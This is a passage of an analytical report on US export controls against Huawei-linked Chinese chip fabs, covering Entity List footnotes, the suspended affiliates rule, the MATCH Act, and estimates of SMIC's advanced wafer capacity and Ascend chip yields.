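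The bureau has called other companies Huawei affiliates, as in its 2019 and 2020 listings, but it did not describe any of the ten firms that way. It may have lacked evidence that Huawei owned them, or it may not have needed to make the claim, because it can list a firm on the basis of risk alone. The rule is consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim that Huawei controls the fabs, but does not confirm it.

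### Footnote 5 and the licence policies

Suppliers need a licence to send any of the ten firms an item subject to US export rules. Those rules cover American goods wherever they are but exclude many foreign-made tools. The bureau extended the requirement for some companies by marking their entries with Footnote 5, which applies a new version of the foreign direct product rule to certain chipmaking equipment.

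An entity's listing can also carry footnote 5, which means the committee believes that the entity makes or develops "advanced-node" chips, or risks doing so. For logic chips, "advanced-node" roughly means processes of 16 or 14 nm and below. Pengxinxu, SiEn and SwaySure received the footnote, but SiCarrier and the other six did not. SiCarrier makes tools rather than chips, so a finding about chip production fits it less well.

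The bureau also applies a stricter licensing policy to SiEn than to the other two chipmakers, Pengxinxu and SwaySure. It presumes denial for everything SiEn wants to buy. For the other two, it presumes denial only for a list of more advanced equipment, including some etching, film deposition and lithography tools. It considers their applications for other items case by case, so they may still get less advanced tools.

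| Firm | Listed | Reason given | Footnote 5 | Licence policy from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | December 2022 | Risk of diversion to an unnamed listed party | Added in December 2024 | Presumption of denial |
| SiEn | December 2024 | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Pengxinxu | December 2024 | Same as SiEn | Yes | Presumption of denial for advanced tools; case by case for other items |
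| SwaySure | December 2024 | Same as SiEn | Yes | Same as Pengxinxu |
| SiCarrier | December 2024 | Same as SiEn | No | Presumption of denial |

The bureau does not explain why it was stricter with SiEn. It may have been because SiEn was further ahead, as it was reportedly already testing production at 14 nm.

### Changes for SMIC, Pengxinwei and JHICC

The same rule tightened the controls on SMIC by adding SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) and a chip research centre in Beijing, both with Footnote 5. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the two had acquired or tried to acquire US tools or components that risked supporting advanced production at listed companies' plants. This finding is stronger than the one about Huawei because it covers past conduct as well as future risk.

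The bureau also gave SMIC and three of its manufacturing subsidiaries the Footnote 5 designation. It now presumed denial of license applications for nearly everything SMIC wanted to buy, except items for making older 200 mm wafers at plants that use that size. It also adopted a stricter policy for seven other entries in the SMIC group, including SJ Semiconductor, the packaging company to which Huawei reportedly sent engineers.

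Pengxinwei and the former memory maker JHICC were already on the list, and the bureau added Footnote 5 to both entries to limit the companies' access to foreign-made items that could support advanced chip production. It again did not mention Huawei when it explained the changes. Its public case for linking Pengxinwei to Huawei therefore remains weaker than its case for SiEn or Pengxinxu, even though press reports tie Pengxinwei to Huawei more closely than most of the others.

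### How the fabs bought tools before they were listed

Naming individual companies mattered because the US barred only some Chinese fabs from buying certain equipment that SMIC needed, depending on who owned the fab and what it made. A fab that was not on the Entity List and said it made only older kinds of chips could often buy this equipment without a licence.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) that, according to his industry sources, SiEn, Pengxinxu (which he calls Pensun) and a fab in Dongguan all bought US equipment legally. SiEn and Pengxinxu told American suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and they denied any affiliation with Huawei.

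The fabs did not have enough customers to use everything they bought. One source described the strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can", in anticipation of tighter controls. SMIC had stockpiled enough lithography machines but was short of tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement at SN2, its 7 nm plant in Shanghai. The sources said Huawei arranged for the idle equipment to go there. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025.

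If those dates are right, the December 2024 listings came in the middle of the deal. The listings could stop SiEn and Pengxinxu from buying more equipment, but the US has little power to stop anyone from moving the machines the two firms already had in China. Moving these machines to SMIC legally would have required a new US licence, but CSIS notes that SMIC was already breaking US rules by making 7 nm chips with American tools, so it had little reason to avoid another violation.

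Footnote 5 also left some time for final purchases. Companies did not have to comply with it until 31 December 2024, and shipments already on their way on 2 January 2025 had until the end of that month to arrive.

CSIS relied on anonymous sources, who were only "under the impression" that all of the equipment had reached SN2. No shipping records or photographs support the account. But it is specific about the sellers, the buyer and the dates, and it explains why fabs with few known customers would have bought so many tools. If SiEn's reported assurances and the reports of its 14 nm tests are both true, SiEn either misled its suppliers or changed its plans soon after giving the assurances.

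The account suggests that SMIC and the linked fabs were cooperating, with Huawei as the go-between. Selling machines to SMIC is closer cooperation than sharing engineers, because the seller gives up capacity it might have used itself. But the sellers had little use for the machines at the time, and might be less willing to sell them if they had customers of their own.

### The suspended affiliates rule

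The Entity List normally applies only to the companies named on it. The 140 names added in December 2024 did not include Dongguan Guangmao, Pengjin High-Tech or SiCarrier's subsidiary Qiyunfang. It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has listed any of them since, or whether Guangmao runs the Dongguan fab that Allen describes as Huawei's own.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would automatically cover any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that November, it explained that indirect stakes count and that stakes are added together. For example, if one listed company owned 30% of a new fab and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the fab.

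The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. So as of early December 2026, the bureau still has to name new affiliates individually.

Even if the rule were in force, it would probably not cover some of the linked firms, because it depends on ownership. It could cover a subsidiary of SiCarrier or a new plant set up by SiEn. It would not automatically cover Guangmao, which Dongguan's state-assets agency oversees, unless listed entities owned at least half of it. Technical help from Huawei, however extensive, would not bring a firm under the rule.

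### Bills in Congress

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, is broader. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for any plant that Huawei owns or controls, or has ever owned or controlled. The restrictions would also apply to plants "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei and to companies that have joint research or technology-transfer agreements with it. The bill would therefore cover a city-owned fab that worked to Huawei's orders.

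The bill as introduced names Huawei, SMIC and Hua Hong, but not SiCarrier or any of the linked fabs, though it could still cover them in several ways. It applies to the facilities of every toolmaker based in China, which would include SiCarrier's, and to any plant that shares an owner with one of those toolmakers. The city of Shenzhen reportedly owns both SiCarrier and SwaySure, so SwaySure's plants could be covered even if Huawei had no connection to them.

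The bill covers all chipmaking plants run by Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the Senate version. Lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for older plants and later moving it to more advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Allen described much the same problem, but in his account smaller firms bought the equipment first.

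The bill has become somewhat softer since April. A substitute text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) replaced the original's policy of denial with a presumption of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives agencies 240 days instead of 150 to issue the main controls.

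Both versions would also require officials to give Congress a list of the covered plants and their owners and operators. The list could settle some questions about who runs the linked fabs, but the June version would let agencies keep it confidential.

The defence bill is not yet law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott has signalled support for adding chip measures to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott approved three export-control bills and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, but this needs to be checked against the final text.

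The Commerce Department's latest chip rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mostly addresses other problems. It restricts AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies and tightens checks on who designs the advanced chips that foundries make, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### China's response

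The Chinese government has objected to US chip controls in general terms. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the US of abusing export controls in the name of national security and harming Chinese companies and global supply chains, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美议员促商务部堵住漏洞，防先进芯片流入受制裁中企* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing made a similar complaint about supply chains in July 2026, when Congress moved to put three export-control measures in the defence bill. These objections do not address whether SiEn, Pengxinxu or the others work for Huawei.

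China has also used its own restrictions as leverage. On 9 November 2026, the day the US extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, China said it would suspend measures against certain US companies for another two months. It tied this to an agreement reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The affiliates rule's future may therefore depend more on those talks than on any new evidence about the fabs.

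## Capacity estimates, and whether the linked fabs supplement or rival SMIC

How much the linked fabs matter to SMIC depends largely on how many advanced wafers each can make. Neither side publishes that number, and outside estimates of current advanced production or capacity range from 7,000 to 70,000 wafers a month. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things.

### What the estimates count

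Estimates of a fab's capacity can be much higher than estimates of its output, especially while engineers are still adjusting new tools. Some estimates cover only the share allocated to one customer or product.

The highest estimates are of SMIC's capacity. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, and called the figure conservative. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that industry sources had told CSIS SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the same date. The analyst Paul Triolo gives a higher estimate in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). He thinks SMIC has enough lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for about 35,000 wafers a month at each of its two advanced Shanghai fabs, SN1 and SN2, and that SN1 probably reached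 that level in 2025.

Estimates of output and allocation are much lower. Two people told Nikkei Asia that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (25 February 2026). Morgan Stanley, counting only AI chips, mostly Huawei's, expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

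| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources (Zafar) | March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm target | 50,000 by end of 2025 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Morgan Stanley (Zafar) | 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips | 7,000 in 2025; 18,000 by 2027 | Bank's own estimate |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SemiAnalysis's own estimate |
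| American Affairs | February 2026 | Capacity that SMIC's ASML machines could support | 70,000 | Talks with industry observers |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | National output of advanced chips | Under 20,000; goal of 100,000 in one to two years | Two unnamed people |

Morgan Stanley's figure is consistent with Nikkei Asia's larger one, with the remaining wafers going to phone processors and other companies' chips. Nikkei Asia's figure is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's. If SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and all of China produced fewer than 20,000 two months later, SMIC was using less than half of its advanced capacity. New tools that weren't yet ready for production could explain part of the gap. But SMIC's fabs as a whole ran at about 93% of capacity in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity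 Crunch* (2026), so that much idle equipment would be surprising. Nikkei Asia's sources may have used a narrower definition of "advanced", or SemiAnalysis's estimate may be too high.

The forecasts are even less certain. Triolo thinks national capacity could approach 100,000 wafers by the end of 2026, counting Hua Hong and Huawei's fabs. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers told Nikkei Asia that restrictions on tools would make it hard to expand that quickly.

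### What SMIC's results leave out

SMIC had a record third quarter in 2026. Its revenue rose by a third from a year earlier, to $3.19 billion, and its production lines ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). It reported a total capacity of 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in the older 8-inch size. That is equivalent to about 496,000 of the 12-inch (300 mm) wafers that advanced fabs use, which have 2.25 times the area.

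SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers for 2026 would be about 12% of that, so even a large change in advanced production could be hard to see in the total. SMIC breaks down its revenue by product type, wafer size and region (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*), but not by process or customer. One executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC avoids describing any of its plants as "advanced".

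Phone chips fell from 21.5% to 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue in a year, and revenue from them fell by roughly a tenth in dollars. This doesn't necessarily mean Huawei is leaving, because the figures cover every phone chip SMIC makes, including cheap ones on old processes. 付 and 王 also note that demand for phones was weak and that SMIC was giving the spare capacity to more profitable products. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited much of the quarter's growth to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Those chips support AI processors, so their sales don't show how many processors SMIC makes.

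### How many wafers Huawei's AI chips need

Yield matters as much as capacity, and estimates of it are just as uncertain. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20% in early 2025 and said that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survived packaging. Morgan Stanley expected a yield of 30% by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027. In February 2026, Triolo relayed a more pessimistic report that fewer than ten of the roughly 60 Ascend chips on each wafer were good.

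The following illustrative example assumes that the 910C's large die yields 30% and that the Ascend 950's smaller die has the same defect density. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation, πr²/A − πd/√(2A), where r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter and A is the die's area. The second term allows for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
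|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 30% | 48% |
| Working dies per wafer | 24 | 69 |
| Finished chips per wafer (two dies each, 75% packaging yield) | 9 | 26 |
| Wafers per month for 1.5 million chips a year | 13,900 | 4,800 |

The 48% follows from the yield formula e^(−D×A), where D is the defect density and A is the die area. A 30% yield at 665 mm² implies about 0.18 fatal defects per square centimetre, so the yield for the smaller, 4 cm² die is e^(−0.18×4), or about 48%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. If their yield were only 30%, perhaps because Huawei uses a newer process for them, 1.5 million chips would need about 7,800 wafers a month.

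Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s. At the yields in the table, that mix requires about 7,400 wafers a month, and fewer from SMIC if some 910Cs use leftover TSMC dies. SMIC could supply that many even if its output is as low as Nikkei Asia's low estimate.

Some published claims don't fit the same arithmetic. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, that would be 1.6 million dies a month if every die worked. At a 30% yield, it would be 480,000 a month, or nearly six million a year, so they may have meant "per year". Triolo similarly equates 100,000 wafers, at 30 good dies each, with three million AI chips a year, though 100,000 wafers a month would yield that many dies every month.

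Phones may well use more of SMIC's advanced wafers than AI does. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and on the same assumptions, with no losses in stacking, making ten million of its newest phone processors would take about 4,000 wafers a month.

### Why memory fabs may be worth more than logic fabs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a tighter limit on Huawei's AI chips in 2026 than logic dies are, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese memory maker, XMC, can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year. At 26 chips per wafer, the logic dies for those chips would take fewer than 800 wafers a month, so another logic fab would not raise the 240,000 total.

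Huawei has partly worked around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the Ascend 950PR, a chip that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the shortage would limit Huawei to about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, compared with more than five million 910Cs if it could get enough HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is five times the lower figure, largely because it includes 750,000 950PRs. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the version with HBM, which makes it less suitable for the stage of running an AI model in which the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights.

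A new memory fab could therefore be worth more to Huawei than a new logic fab for the next year or two, if it could make HBM. Epoch AI expects SwaySure and JHICC to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Triolo expects SwaySure to increase HBM production as early as 2027, but this seems optimistic. He also writes that little technical information about SwaySure's memory is public. An HBM maker has to stack and connect DRAM dies as well as produce them, so the reported plan for a large SwaySure DRAM plant would not be enough on its own.

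If SwaySure succeeded, it would help SMIC, since every additional stack of HBM creates demand for logic dies. Logic could also become the main limit again. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which CXMT devotes 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch's own figures through 2028 assume that HBM remains the main limit, but it acknowledges that packaging or logic could run short first. If Huawei designed chips with more computing power for each gigabyte of memory, SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck.

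### The case for rivalry

The claim that the linked fabs could overtake SMIC comes mainly from an August 2025 Financial Times report on three plants meant to serve Huawei. The Standard wrote that the plants' combined output could exceed the current capacity of SMIC's similar lines, and relayed that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. If both plans succeeded, the three plants might have only a little more than half of SMIC's new capacity. Patel and colleagues repeated the claim more strongly, writing that the fabs' production could "entirely exceed SMIC" by 2026.

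If Huawei owns and operates these fabs, as Patel and colleagues believe, it has good reason to move its orders there from SMIC. They estimate that its network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei would hardly need to spend so much on separate fabs if it only wanted to help SMIC. But this spending is a poor guide to how much the fabs will produce, because some of the linked firms reportedly sold their tools to SMIC.

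Triolo better explains what the two sides are competing for, describing "two competing yet complementary spheres of influence", one around Huawei and the other around SMIC and the established toolmakers. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, backs Huawei's side, while the industry ministry's 344-billion-yuan chip fund concentrates on SMIC's. Huawei's companies also hire engineers away from the rest of the industry, which has caused resentment.

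Some industry insiders who spoke to Triolo think Huawei could move most or all of its advanced production to Shenzhen once its fabs there work at commercial scale. SMIC would then lose its largest 7 nm customer. Losing Huawei's phone processors might hurt SMIC more than losing Ascend, because the AI companies that took over the capacity would probably want large, low-yielding dies.

Triolo relies mostly on unnamed industry observers, and he was too sceptical about SMIC's N+3 process, which TechInsights had already confirmed when he wrote. He also criticises US export controls and refuses to use SemiAnalysis's estimates because he thinks the firm has an interest in showing that the controls work. Their shared expectation that Huawei will run its own advanced fabs is therefore notable.

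### The case for supplement

SMIC could replace Huawei's orders more easily than most foundries could, because it doesn't have the capacity to make all the advanced chips its Chinese customers want. Patel and colleagues, the analysts most convinced that Huawei owns the linked fabs, expect new Huawei fabs to free SMIC's lines for companies such as Cambricon, an AI chip designer popular with ByteDance. They also expect Huawei and SMIC to work together on yields and on the next process, so they don't think Huawei's fabs would simply take business from SMIC.

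Central and local officials help decide how much SMIC capacity each chip designer receives, two people told Nikkei Asia. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit and several smaller companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the authorities were rationing SMIC's limited output and directing it to Huawei, according to TrendForce. Under rationing, a new fab for Huawei would mainly free SMIC capacity for the other designers. But they would still need memory, and Epoch AI expects them to compete with Huawei for CXMT's HBM.

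Although SMIC is rationing customers, the linked fabs still compete with it for tools, engineers and public money. SMIC can't use a lithography machine that goes to a linked fab in Shenzhen, and the machine may make fewer good chips there than it would at SMIC, which has years more experience with 7 nm production.

Hua Hong's new 7 nm line is perhaps the best evidence that Huawei is willing to support capacity outside its own network. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* reports that Huali, Hua Hong's contract-chipmaking affiliate, began developing 7 nm chips at its Fab 6 with help from Chinese toolmakers including SiCarrier, which tested its equipment in Shenzhen. Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* relays a Reuters report that Huawei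 was also involved, which fits Nikkei Asia's account of technical support.

The chip designer Biren is using the line to prepare a design for manufacture. Biren's AI chips compete with Ascend, so Huawei has reportedly helped a foundry that will make chips for a rival. Huawei may have helped because the government wanted it to, or because SiCarrier gains a customer. At the yields in the example, three thousand wafers a month would produce about 320,000 chips the size of the 910C each year, though a new line's yields would probably be lower.

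### Whether the three plants have shipped advanced chips

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of any of the three plants shipping advanced chips. According to the Financial Times's timetable, all three should be running by the end of 2026, but Triolo doubted this. He described Huawei's fab effort as two sites in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, probably the same three plants, and thought they would struggle in 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm.

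He expected Pengxinwei to bring some 7 nm capacity online by late 2026, starting with the Ascend 950 and a smaller number of 910Cs. That could have happened without outsiders noticing. Ahmad and Wagner's June teardown covered a phone processor, and even a teardown of an Ascend chip might not reveal which fab made it. But a plant that rivalled all of SMIC's advanced lines would need so many tools, staff and customers that it would be much harder to hide.
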